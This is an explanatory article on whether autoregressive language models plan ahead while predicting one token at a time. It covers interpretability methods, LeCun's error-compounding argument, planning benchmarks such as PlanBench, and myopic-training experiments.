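# Whether language models plan ahead while predicting one token at a time

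## Next-token prediction and what counts as planning

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Most of the models behind today's chatbots are autoregressive, which means they produce text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Developers first train them only to predict the next token in a large body of existing text. Many people infer that such a model picks each token without any internal representation of later tokens influencing the choice. This view, the next-token-only reading, is a claim about the network's internals, and researchers have been testing it by examining them, often on small tasks such as finishing a rhyming couplet. Their results conflict, partly because people mean different things by "planning".

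### How the network computes one token

The model first splits its input into tokens, often in places a reader would not. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. Each token occupies a position, and the model turns it into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the update as addition, in which each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is an activation, and the experiments on planning read or alter these activations.

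Two kinds of component update the residual stream at each position. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works within a single position. Attention moves information between positions. At position i, it takes a weighted sum of information from the residual streams at positions up to and including i, with weights that depend on the text, and adds the sum to the stream at i. A causal mask blocks later positions. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the residual stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalisation step turns the scores into probabilities.

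A forward pass is one run of the model from input to probabilities. It yields a prediction at every position, but a chatbot uses only the last one to pick a token, then appends that token to the text and runs the model again. As Lincroft and colleagues put it, each run has only the trained weights and the text so far to work with. Even so, intermediate results persist from one token to the next, because the causal mask prevents any position from reading later ones. Appending a token therefore leaves the activations at all earlier positions unchanged, and the next run arrives at the same vectors again (in practice, software usually stores them to save the work). Whatever the network computed at the end of a poem's first line is still there for every word of the second line.

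### What the training loss scores

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights to make that product large on real text. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign gives a quantity to minimise, the loss:

loss = − Σ log p(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁, …, tᵢ), summed over the positions i

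The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gave the actual next token. A probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss (with natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6.

Any probability distribution over whole couplets can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, even that of a poet who always picks the rhyme first and fills in the line afterwards. The loss depends on the network only through those probabilities. Suppose two networks give identical probabilities everywhere. In one, the activation at the end of the first line already encodes a rhyme word, which the network uses at later positions. The other computes the rhyme from scratch at the last position of the second line. Both have exactly the same loss, so the loss can't be used to determine which network chose the rhyme in advance.

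The architecture allows the first arrangement. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the output at position i as a function of only tokens 1 to i, so each term of the loss measures one immediate prediction. But attention at later positions reads earlier activations, and transformers (the type of network described above) do store information at one position that they use at another. The activation at a line break has to support a prediction of the next line's first word, but a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers can hold other information too. Whether training leads the network to use that extra capacity depends on how later losses affect earlier activations.

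### Three claims inside the next-token-only reading

People who hold the next-token-only reading tend to assert several things at once:

1. The representation claim: no activation represents a word that comes later.
2. The influence claim: no representation of a later word affects the token the model is choosing now.
3. The ability claim: the model cannot solve planning problems, such as finding a sequence of steps that reaches a goal.

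An experiment showing that a representation of a later word influences a model's output refutes both the claim that no such representation exists and the claim that none has any influence. Showing only that the representation exists does not refute the second claim. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Someone who inspected its activations at "4" could probably predict the later "10", even if the model were not planning. In the second, a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is" and then "Austin". An activation at "Texas" may well represent Austin one token early, and deleting it may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But the model would very likely have written "is" anyway, since predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital. The second example therefore refutes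 the claim that no representation of a later word exists, but not the claim that such a representation has no influence on the choice of "is".

The claim that language models have limited planning ability bears less directly on whether they plan ahead while predicting tokens. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 which found that models had limited ability to plan when they had to lay the plan out in text. They do not dispute this finding, but reply that a simpler, heuristic kind of planning could exist alongside it, much as people who are poor at planning in general still plan ahead while speaking. Newer models may do better on such tests, but even a model that failed every one could still choose its rhymes early.

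Success at planning problems would not settle the influence claim either. Maar and colleagues distinguish explicit planning, where the plan is part of the model's output, from implicit planning, where it exists only in hidden activations. A model that writes out ten steps and then follows them is planning explicitly, and it could do so even if each token depended only on the preceding text.

### Planning, improvisation, look-ahead and search

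The most useful definitions of implicit planning are causal. For Hanna and Ameisen, forward planning requires an internal representation of a word or concept that causes the model to produce it somewhere after the next token. Backward planning requires that the same representation also cause the model to choose words in between that make the later word fit. If a model writes "an" because it already represents "accountant" as a later word, its choice of article is backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen require both forward and backward planning for latent planning, and the Austin case does not meet that standard.

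Maar and colleagues use the same two terms more loosely. They define forward planning as creating a representation that encodes *properties* of a later word, and they consider causation only when asking whether the planning succeeded. A model that had settled on the sound "-ight" without settling on "night" or "light" would count. This is reasonable to study, but it is a weaker finding than showing that the model has chosen a word, and a reader comparing headline results needs to know which of the two an experiment tested for.

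The rival account is that the model improvises, writing the line token by token and choosing a constrained word, such as a rhyme, only when it reaches that word's position. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turn this account into a test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. An improvising model may have an internal unit that promotes the rhyme word, but tampering with that unit affects the output only if done immediately before the word. Tampering earlier changes neither the rhyme nor the words leading up to it.

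Look-ahead means computing the consequences of future moves or steps in order to choose the current one, much as a chess player does. Search is a more systematic form of look-ahead, in which a system generates several candidate continuations, evaluates where each leads and compares them to choose one. A model can aim at a word without doing either. It could choose a target word by association and write towards it without working out how the line would go with a different target.

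A couplet from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the differences between these accounts. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The finished text is consistent with every account. An improvising model could get as far as "starving" and only then settle on "rabbit", because it rhymes with "grab it" and fits the talk of carrots and hunger. The researchers expected roughly this, but their experiment went against it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes their guess as parallel paths, one for sense and one for rhyme, meeting at the end of the line.

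The accounts make different predictions about what information the activations contain at the line break, before the model begins the second line, and about what happens if someone removes that information.

| Account | Is "rabbit" represented at the line break? | Effect on the last word of removing it there | Effect on the words in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvisation | Perhaps, but the model makes no use of it | None | None |
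| Forward planning alone | Yes | A different last word | None |
| Forward and backward planning | Yes | A different last word | They change to suit the new ending |

The middle row is hard to classify. For Nainani and colleagues, planning requires that an intervention remove the target and also change both the next token and at least one intermediate token. A representation that fixed the ending early but left the rest of the line alone would fail this test, though it would not be improvisation in the ordinary sense either. Showing look-ahead would require more than anything in the table. There would have to be evidence that the model represents how the line would turn out with "rabbit" and with, say, "habit", and that it uses this information to choose between them.

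The sound that the second line has to match is already in the prompt, so if the activation at the line break carries an "-it" sound, it may only reflect what the network has already read. Nainani and colleagues met a similar problem with whole words, and they record "can't say" when the supposed target already occurs in the prompt.

### Reading an activation and changing it

Filling in the table requires tools for reading activations without affecting the run, and tools for changing an activation to see what the model then writes.

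A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. For the couplet, one would collect activations at the line break from many poems and train the probe to name the word that later ended the second line. If it beats a sensible baseline on new poems, the activations contain information about that word. The baseline matters because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a probe can learn to do the task by itself. Given only the sound of "grab it", a capable classifier might guess "rabbit" without any plan to read. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also repeats the standard warning that high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information, so even an accurate probe cannot establish that a plan influences the second line. A related technique, the logit lens, needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding step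 to an intermediate activation and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The same warning applies to it.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with three forward passes. The first runs a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". The second runs a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The third runs the target prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one layer and one position with the one from the source run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to cause the change in that context. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else.

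*Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies this to couplets and names the two grades of evidence separately. A position and layer hold a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode the coming rhyme word there much better than at other positions. They form a causally active planning site only if swapping in the activation from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the ending towards that rhyme. This swap, called patching, is good for locating such a site but less good for identifying what it contains, because it carries over the whole vector, which may include a memory of the first line's sound as well as, or instead of, a chosen word. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that the result can also depend on the choice of prompts, how they contrast, the size of the patched piece and the measure of success.

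Ablation removes part of a network's computation, usually by setting a feature to zero. A feature is a sparsely active and often interpretable unit that an auxiliary model has learned from the network's activations. If a "rabbit" feature is active at the line break and the model stops writing "rabbit" when that feature is zeroed, the feature was contributing. But deleting parts of a network can also do general damage. Hanna and Ameisen checked for this by zeroing randomly chosen features active at the same position, which occasionally hurt performance. They also multiplied features by five on prompts the models had got wrong. Performance improved when they amplified the planning features but not random ones, which is harder to explain as damage. An ablation with no effect is also ambiguous, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

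Steering adds or subtracts a direction in a model's activation space during a run. Maar and colleagues find a direction by averaging the activations over many first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracting the average over lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiplying the difference by 1.5. They then add it at one token near the end of the first line and let the model continue. The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this assumption as a useful approximation that holds only in some settings. In their view, successful steering is evidence of causal influence but does not by itself explain the mechanism, because the added vector may affect several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use. Steering too strongly produces nonsense, which Nainani and colleagues do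 not count as evidence of planning.

Adding a representation and suppressing one test different things. If a researcher adds a representation of "green" at the line break and the model writes a sensible line ending in "green", then the model can write towards a target that someone else has supplied. Suppressing a "rabbit" representation is a better test of whether the model sets such targets itself, because that representation was already present in the unmodified run.

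## Arguments that models writing one token at a time cannot plan

The best-known arguments that language models don't plan beyond the next token are based on how autoregressive models produce text, or on tasks that such models have failed. Only some of the claims in these arguments imply anything about activations inside the network.

### Errors that accumulate with length

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted a short probabilistic argument online in 2023. A Japanese note, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "autoregressive LLMs are bound to err"), reproduces his wording. With the premises he left unstated added, it runs:

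1. Each new token has some probability e of leaving the set of correct answers.
2. That probability is the same at every position, whatever happened at the others.
3. An answer that has left the set never gets back into it.
4. An answer of n tokens is therefore correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

With e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time and a 500-token answer about 0.7% of the time (0.99^500). Cutting e to 0.0001 raises the 500-token figure to 95%, but a 50,000-token answer is still correct only about 0.7% of the time. LeCun concluded that training can shrink e but not remove the problem, and that the solution is to make language models non-autoregressive. He repeated this view in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

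Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether trained systems satisfy the assumptions. LeCun himself has doubts about the independence assumption, which he called "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

The formula actually needs less than full independence. Let hᵢ be the chance of an error at token i, given that every token before it is correct. The chance that the whole text is correct is then

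(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

however the errors depend on one another, and LeCun's formula is the case where every hᵢ equals e. So the question is whether h falls, stays level or rises as a text gets longer.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the error rate falls for most tokens as context builds up. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context, and they expect the error rate on the rest to approach zero. In a 500-token answer, that leaves 45 "key" tokens. If each has a 1% chance of error and the others have none, the answer is correct 64% of the time. But if the share of key tokens stays at 9%, the chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially with length, only more slowly, and a 5,000-token answer is correct about 1% of the time. The decay is slower than exponential only if the number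 of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that it does, but acknowledge that nobody has measured the quantities in their model together on one benchmark.

However, LeCun's formula is too optimistic for repetitive tasks with a single right answer at each step. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors on such tasks accumulate faster than they would if they were independent, and that accuracy drops sharply at lengths typically between about 10 and 300.

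The assumption that an answer never recovers from an error is weaker. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still asserts that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself. A model indeed cannot delete a token, but it can write "wait, that's wrong" and continue from there. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong estimate, revise it and finish with the right answer, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 1% per token and, once off track, gets back with probability 5% per token. The chance of being on track then levels off at 0.05/(0.01 + 0.05), or about 83%, as the text gets longer.

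Older results on how often models recover from errors are not encouraging. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that two models predicted the last digit of an answer better when the preceding digits were correct, and suggests that a model that has produced wrong output may continue to do so. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues report that GPT-4 did worse on graph-colouring problems when it criticised and revised its own solutions, because it failed to recognise correct ones and kept revising.

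The error curve, whatever its true shape, is little evidence about whether a model plans. Like the training loss, e describes only outputs, so a model that plans can have the same e as one that improvises, though planning should lower e if it has any effect. No prediction about activations follows from the argument. Even a model certain to go wrong eventually might plan throughout, much as a chess player who blunders once in a hundred moves still thinks ahead.

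LeCun claims more directly in the same interview that a language model produces one token after another "without planning the answer". People, he says, plan what they are going to say in an abstract form that doesn't depend on whether they will say it in French or English. If models don't plan, their activations should contain no representation of what the answer will say before they start writing it. His main evidence that a model's reasoning is primitive is that the model spends the same amount of computation on every token.

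### A fixed amount of computation per token

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system that takes constant time to produce the next token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Their example, given in a footnote, is a model asked to answer yes or no to whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. This problem is semi-decidable, meaning that a procedure can eventually confirm any theorem that does follow but may run forever on one that doesn't. Because the model takes no longer over a hard case than an easy one, it can't, in general, be working out the answer.

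The computation in a forward pass isn't strictly constant, since attention has more positions to read in a longer text. But it doesn't depend on how hard the question is, so no single pass can solve every instance of a problem like this. That limits how much look-ahead fits into one pass, but it doesn't show that the model cannot plan. A chess program given one second per move still looks ahead as far as that second allows, and choosing a rhyme before writing a seven-word line may need very little computation.

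The architecture limits how many steps in a row a model can compute before it writes a token. Attention at each layer can read only the output of earlier layers, so a chain of steps that each depend on the previous one can't be longer than the number of layers, however long the text is. Writing a token gets around this limit because the next pass takes that token as input and can build on it. A model that writes a thousand tokens of intermediate work therefore has a thousand passes in sequence.

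Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate the objection that a model can use chain-of-thought prompting, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering. They respond in a footnote that this changes the original prompt or training. That is a fair point about what a single pass can do, but it means the argument doesn't apply to a model that writes more when the problem is harder, as many current ones do.

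### Problems solved without written working

The height of the ceiling is something researchers can measure, by making models answer without any working. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star graphs: a central node with several branches of equal length. The model receives the connections, the centre and a target at the end of one branch, and must name the first node on the way to the target. Every branch looks the same from the centre, so to beat guessing the model has to trace the right one over its whole length, and it has to do so before producing any output. (An earlier study reported complete failure on this task, which the next section takes up.)

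Xu and colleagues trained each model on graphs of a single depth and rewarded only the final answer. An eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, learned to solve three-step graphs. GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen3-32B, after fine-tuning, reached five steps. GPT-5.4, which they could test only with examples in the prompt and with its reasoning switched off, reached seven. Models trained to write out the search solved twenty-step graphs, the largest attempted, after only 20 training updates.

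By the study's lenient standard, a model reached a depth if it beat chance by a statistically clear margin for at least one number of branches, so a model that reached seven steps did not necessarily solve seven-step problems reliably. The limit also depends partly on what models learn in training, not only on how many layers they have. Models trained on five-step graphs could often solve deeper ones, up to eight steps, while models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers managed at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of shallow and deep problems.

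Where the small transformer succeeded with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the path between the target and the centre, and moved backwards along that path from layer to layer. Where it failed, its attention was spread roughly evenly over the graph. This is the pattern we would expect if the model traced the path within a single forward pass, though attention patterns don't by themselves establish a mechanism.

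More recent measurements found a higher limit for one model. The online post *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought* describes tests in which many models had to answer 19 kinds of task immediately, with token counts and outputs checked for hidden reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed about 7.2 dependent arithmetic steps at a 50% success rate, compared with 4.1 for the next best models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1. The gap was smaller on questions that chain facts together, with 3.6 facts for Astra and 2.8 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

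One of the problems given to Astra looks much like planning. It had to find the lowest total weight of any route from D to L in a network of twelve nodes and twenty weighted connections. The connection out of D with the lowest weight leads to A and has weight 2, but every route that starts that way totals at least 49. The best routes start with a higher-weight connection, to F, and total 45. Astra answered 45, and none of the next 35 models on the post's index got it right. The author chose this example because only Astra had solved it, so it shows the upper end of what the model can do, not its usual performance.

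The post's author warns that the research relied heavily on language models and that the exact figures depend somewhat on choices made along the way. The author suspects, without proof, that Astra has a looped design, which runs the same layers more than once and so fits more sequential steps into a pass. A commenter instead suspected heavy training on similar synthetic problems. In either case, a model that answers "45" must have compared routes somehow or used a shortcut that worked as well, and telling which would require examining its activations.

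These results fit a modest version of the constant-time argument quite well. There is a limit on what models can do in a single pass, which is low compared with what the same models can do when they write out their steps, and that limit has changed. The results don't fit the stronger conclusion that nothing resembling planning can happen in a single pass.

### GPT-4's failures at constrained writing

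Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, based their argument on specific failures of GPT-4. They had early access to the model and were mostly impressed by it, but they ended with tasks that they thought exposed the limits of next-word prediction. One was to write a short poem whose last line repeats the words of its first line in reverse order and is still grammatical. GPT-4 wrote an ordinary first line, and the reversed version at the end was gibberish.

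Bubeck and colleagues attribute GPT-4's failure to generating text word by word without looking ahead. They apparently reason that, for the last line to work, a writer must choose the first line with the last in mind. Since GPT-4 chose a first line that could not work, they conclude that it had not considered the last line when it wrote the first.

Unlike the error-accumulation argument, this one implies something about activations, namely that while GPT-4 was writing the first line, it should have had no representation of the last line that influenced its choice. GPT-4's failure is some evidence for that, on this task. But very few English sentences still make sense with their words reversed, and most people would need to try several candidates on paper before finding one. The poem tests whether a model can search over whole lines, which takes much more than holding one rhyme word in mind.

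Bubeck and colleagues also gave GPT-4 arithmetic problems such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, for which it answered 88 instead of 92. It did far better when they asked it to write out the steps. They count these errors as a lack of planning too, but the answer was the next thing the model had to produce. A model that gets it wrong had too little computation or used it badly, and the mistake doesn't show whether the model represents later words.

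### Blocksworld and PlanBench

A few striking failures are weak evidence about a model's general ability, so Kambhampati's group built a benchmark to measure it systematically. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) uses problems from research on classical AI planning. The most widely reported part is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves coloured blocks around a table one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. The prompt gives these rules in English, a solved example, and a new starting arrangement with a goal. The model writes a list of actions, and a program checks whether each action is legal at that point and whether the last one reaches the goal.

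In one of their problems, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four actions, which are to take yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. This plan starts with yellow because orange has to move two actions later. GPT-4's plan was valid but had six actions because it also took red off blue unnecessarily.

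Taking every stack apart and then building the goal from the table up solves every Blocksworld problem, and following this procedure never requires working out what a particular move will lead to. So whether a model's plan is valid doesn't establish whether the model looked ahead.

GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the 600 Blocksworld problems, and the older InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8%. PlanBench also contains versions in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of the actions and objects. These are the same problems for a classical planning program, but they were far harder for language models. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) retested a range of models in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. The best score on ordinary Blocksworld was 62.6%, from Llama 3.1 405B, but no standard language model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, the version with misleading words. The group argues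 that such models do approximate retrieval, which means they recall plans that resemble the problem, and that a change of vocabulary breaks the resemblance.

This argument is persuasive about how those models handled whole plans, but it is much weaker evidence about what their activations represent. A plan counts as wrong if a single action is illegal, so by the same arithmetic that LeCun used, a model that gets each action right 90% of the time completes only 35% of ten-action plans. While writing "take yellow off orange", a model might represent that it will pick up orange next, and still get the blocks' positions wrong three lines later. It might also compute the right action and then output a different one, as a chess-playing network in a later section sometimes does. Failure on PlanBench shows that whatever preparation the model made wasn't enough to produce a valid plan.

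### Planning benchmarks with reasoning models

The scores are now badly out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which is a model trained to write a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week or so, and it solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. But it was still brittle, solving 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 actions and writing out a full, impossible plan for 54% of the problems that had no solution. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a fuller evaluation, found a similar drop in another domain, from 94% to 52%, when the names were obfuscated.

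In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 much harder, newly generated problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They gave the models no tools and checked every plan with a program. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than Scorpion Maidu, a specialised planning program that won one of the competition's tracks.

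| Test | System | Ordinary names | Obfuscated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench Blocksworld, 600 problems | GPT-4, one example | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| | Llama 3.1 405B, no example | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| | o1-preview, no example | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Competition domains, 360 problems | GPT-4.1 | 20 solved | 0 solved |
| | GPT-5 | 205 solved | 152 solved |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 solved | 231 solved |
| | Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 solved | 234 solved |

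The small drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro counts against the retrieval explanation, although its written reasoning shows that in four of the eight domains it often recognised the underlying domain from structure alone. It identified Sokoban, for instance, from a grid with boxes to push. But it solved seven fewer problems in total across those four domains and seven fewer across the other four, so recognition doesn't seem to explain much of its success.

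Progress is uneven. In a domain about planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems, while the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The classical planners also typically need only seconds on one processor core. On four PlanBench datasets, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of about 97% for Gemini-3-flash without help but 76.6% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.4 without help did much worse than the paper's proposed agent system. Still, the claim that language models cannot plan is false if it means that they cannot produce plans even when their output length is not limited.

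Almost all of this success is explicit planning. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 to its training for problems that require reasoning. They also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more on the obfuscated problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. In Blocksworld, it often wrote out the recipe of taking everything apart. The scores can't show what the model represents while choosing any one of those tokens.

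### Rhymes and valid plans

Critics can use the same gap to answer the experiments on poems. Kambhampati and colleagues wrote before the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplets appeared, but their account of planning applies to it directly. For them, planning requires knowing the available actions and being able to assemble that knowledge into a plan that can be carried out despite interference between subgoals. They complain that enthusiasts mistake the knowledge for the plan. A model's "wedding plan" can look sensible because nobody checks whether one step makes a later one impossible.

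By this standard, ending a line with "rabbit" hardly counts as planning. The model has one goal, and almost nothing it writes earlier in the line can put that goal out of reach. "His hunger was like a starving" leads to "rabbit", and so would hundreds of other openings. In Blocksworld, by contrast, putting a block in the wrong place can add several moves. Someone could therefore accept every claim about the couplets and still think the same model would be very bad at logistics.

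That seems right, but it and the failures in Blocksworld are relevant only to the claim about ability. Evidence that would interest both sides has to come from tasks in which an early choice can limit later ones. For example, writing "a" rules out "accountant" as the next word.

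## Whether training on the next token rewards preparing for later ones

Training can reward a network for preparing for later predictions, even though each term of the training loss scores a single next-token prediction. How strong this incentive is and when it fails are less settled. Most evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks.

### How a later loss changes earlier activations

For each weight in the network, training software calculates how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. These rates of change make up the gradient.

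Suppose the couplet about the carrot appears in the training data. The model has to predict "rabbit" after "starving". Attention at "starving" reads the activation at the line break, so the loss on "rabbit" depends on that activation and on the weights that produced it. If more information about rhymes at the line break would have made "rabbit" more probable, the gradient shifts the weights towards storing that information there. This happens even though the model predicts only the next word, "His", at the line break.

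Wu and colleagues make this explicit by pretending that each position has its own copy of the weights. Let θᵢ be the copy at position i and ℓⱼ the loss on the prediction at position j. Since position j reads only positions up to j, the whole gradient is

Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, summed over all pairs of positions with i ≤ j

A three-token text gives six terms. The three where i equals j train each position to improve its own prediction. The other three train position 1 to help with the predictions at positions 2 and 3, and position 2 to help with the prediction at position 3. Real models use the same weights at every position, so all six terms add up to a single update.

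### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Earlier activations help with later predictions, but the later-token terms in the gradient may not be the reason. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. Pre-caching means the network computes something because later positions will need it, even though it doesn't help with the current prediction. The breadcrumbs explanation is that whatever helps most with the current prediction also happens to be what later positions need.

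Myopic training separates breadcrumbs from pre-caching by cutting the gradient from later tokens' losses to earlier positions. Attention still reads earlier activations, but the training software treats them as fixed numbers, so the loss at a position changes only the computation done at that position. A myopic network can still leave breadcrumbs, but training doesn't reward it for pre-caching. The difference in loss between it and an ordinary network, called the "myopia gap", therefore measures how much pre-caching lowers the loss. The proof that this method produces a myopic network assumes a loss surface with a single minimum, which real networks don't have, so in practice the gap is an estimate.

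They first tried a task in which preparation is close to indispensable. The input is a series of random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, each with an on/off flag. When the flag is off, the correct output is the current number. When it is on, which happens with probability p, the correct output is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer transformer can compute sin(10xₙ) in its first layer at every position, even though this value doesn't affect the current output. When the flag comes on, its second layer can add up ten of the stored values. Without them, the second layer would have to compute ten sines at once, which is much harder for a network of this size.

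With p at 0.3, the ordinary network's error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26. Even with p at 0.01, when any given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed (0.99^10), the errors were 0.096 and 1.10. Linear probes also recovered sin(10xₙ) from the ordinary network's first layer. The probes couldn't have computed the sine themselves, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) are almost uncorrelated.

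Multiplication gave a similar result. When Wu and colleagues padded the numbers with extra zeros, ordinary networks became more accurate and myopic ones less accurate. They suggest that ordinary training, unlike myopic training, rewards a network for using the padding positions to compute.

### The myopia gap in language models

The effect is much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on web text, in sequences of 64 tokens. The loss per token was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could not read earlier positions. The myopic network therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text while relying only on breadcrumbs.

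The ordinary network appears to sacrifice little next-token accuracy to help later positions. A second network was trained only to predict the next token, using the ordinary network's activations from earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia family of open models and found that the gap widened with model size, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest they tried. This fits later findings that planning grows with model size. These runs started from models that had already been through ordinary training, so the gaps aren't directly comparable with GPT-2's. Throughout training of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the part of the gradient from each position's own prediction stayed larger than the part from later tokens.

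These results suggest that small language models do little pre-caching, but they are weak evidence about rhymes, because the loss is an average over all tokens. If preparation lowered the loss on a rhyme word by 2, and one token in a thousand were such a word, the average loss would fall by 0.002, far too little to notice in a gap of 0.12.

The breadcrumbs explanation is also compatible with planning, because a representation of a later word can affect the current choice. If a representation of "rabbit" at the line break helps the model predict "His", it lowers the loss on the next token, so myopic training would reward it too. It has to be pre-caching only if the model stores it at the line break and doesn't use it until later. A small myopia gap is therefore not evidence that models plan only for the next token.

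### The star-graph task

The gradient from later tokens rewards preparation only if later predictions would be worse without it. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) constructed a task where later predictions are no worse without preparation. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors assumes a model whose individual predictions are mostly right, but Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training can fail to produce such a model.

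Their task uses star graphs like those of the previous section, but the model has to write out the whole path from the centre to the goal. Take a graph with two paths of three steps each. The prompt lists the connections in random order, each with the node nearer the centre first, and then gives the start and the goal:

4→8, 7→3, 12→5, 9→4, 7→9, 3→12; start 7, goal 8

The correct answer is 7, 9, 4, 8. Training uses teacher forcing, which means that the input always contains the correct earlier part of the answer, whatever the model itself would have written. The four nodes of the answer then differ greatly in difficulty:

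- The 7 is already in the prompt as the start.
- To predict 9, the model has to choose between 7→3 and 7→9, which look alike. It can do so by working backwards from the goal, since 8 comes after 4 and 4 comes after 9.
- To predict 4, it sees the correct 9 in its input, and only one connection starts with 9. It can copy the other end without considering the goal.
- To predict 8, it looks up the 4 in the same way.

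Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up involuntary cues from its trainer. Networks learn it quickly. The loss on the later nodes then falls close to zero, and so does the gradient from those nodes to earlier positions. Because a later position can do the lookup by itself, storing results in advance helps less than it did in the sine task, where a later position couldn't do the work alone.

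The only loss left is on the first step, and getting just some of the backward lookups right doesn't reduce it. A network that gets three of four right still does no better than guessing. If there were ten candidate operations for each of the four lookups, training would have to find the one combination in 10,000 that works. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that the search is much shorter if the network tends to repeat one operation at every step, or if earlier training included worked solutions.

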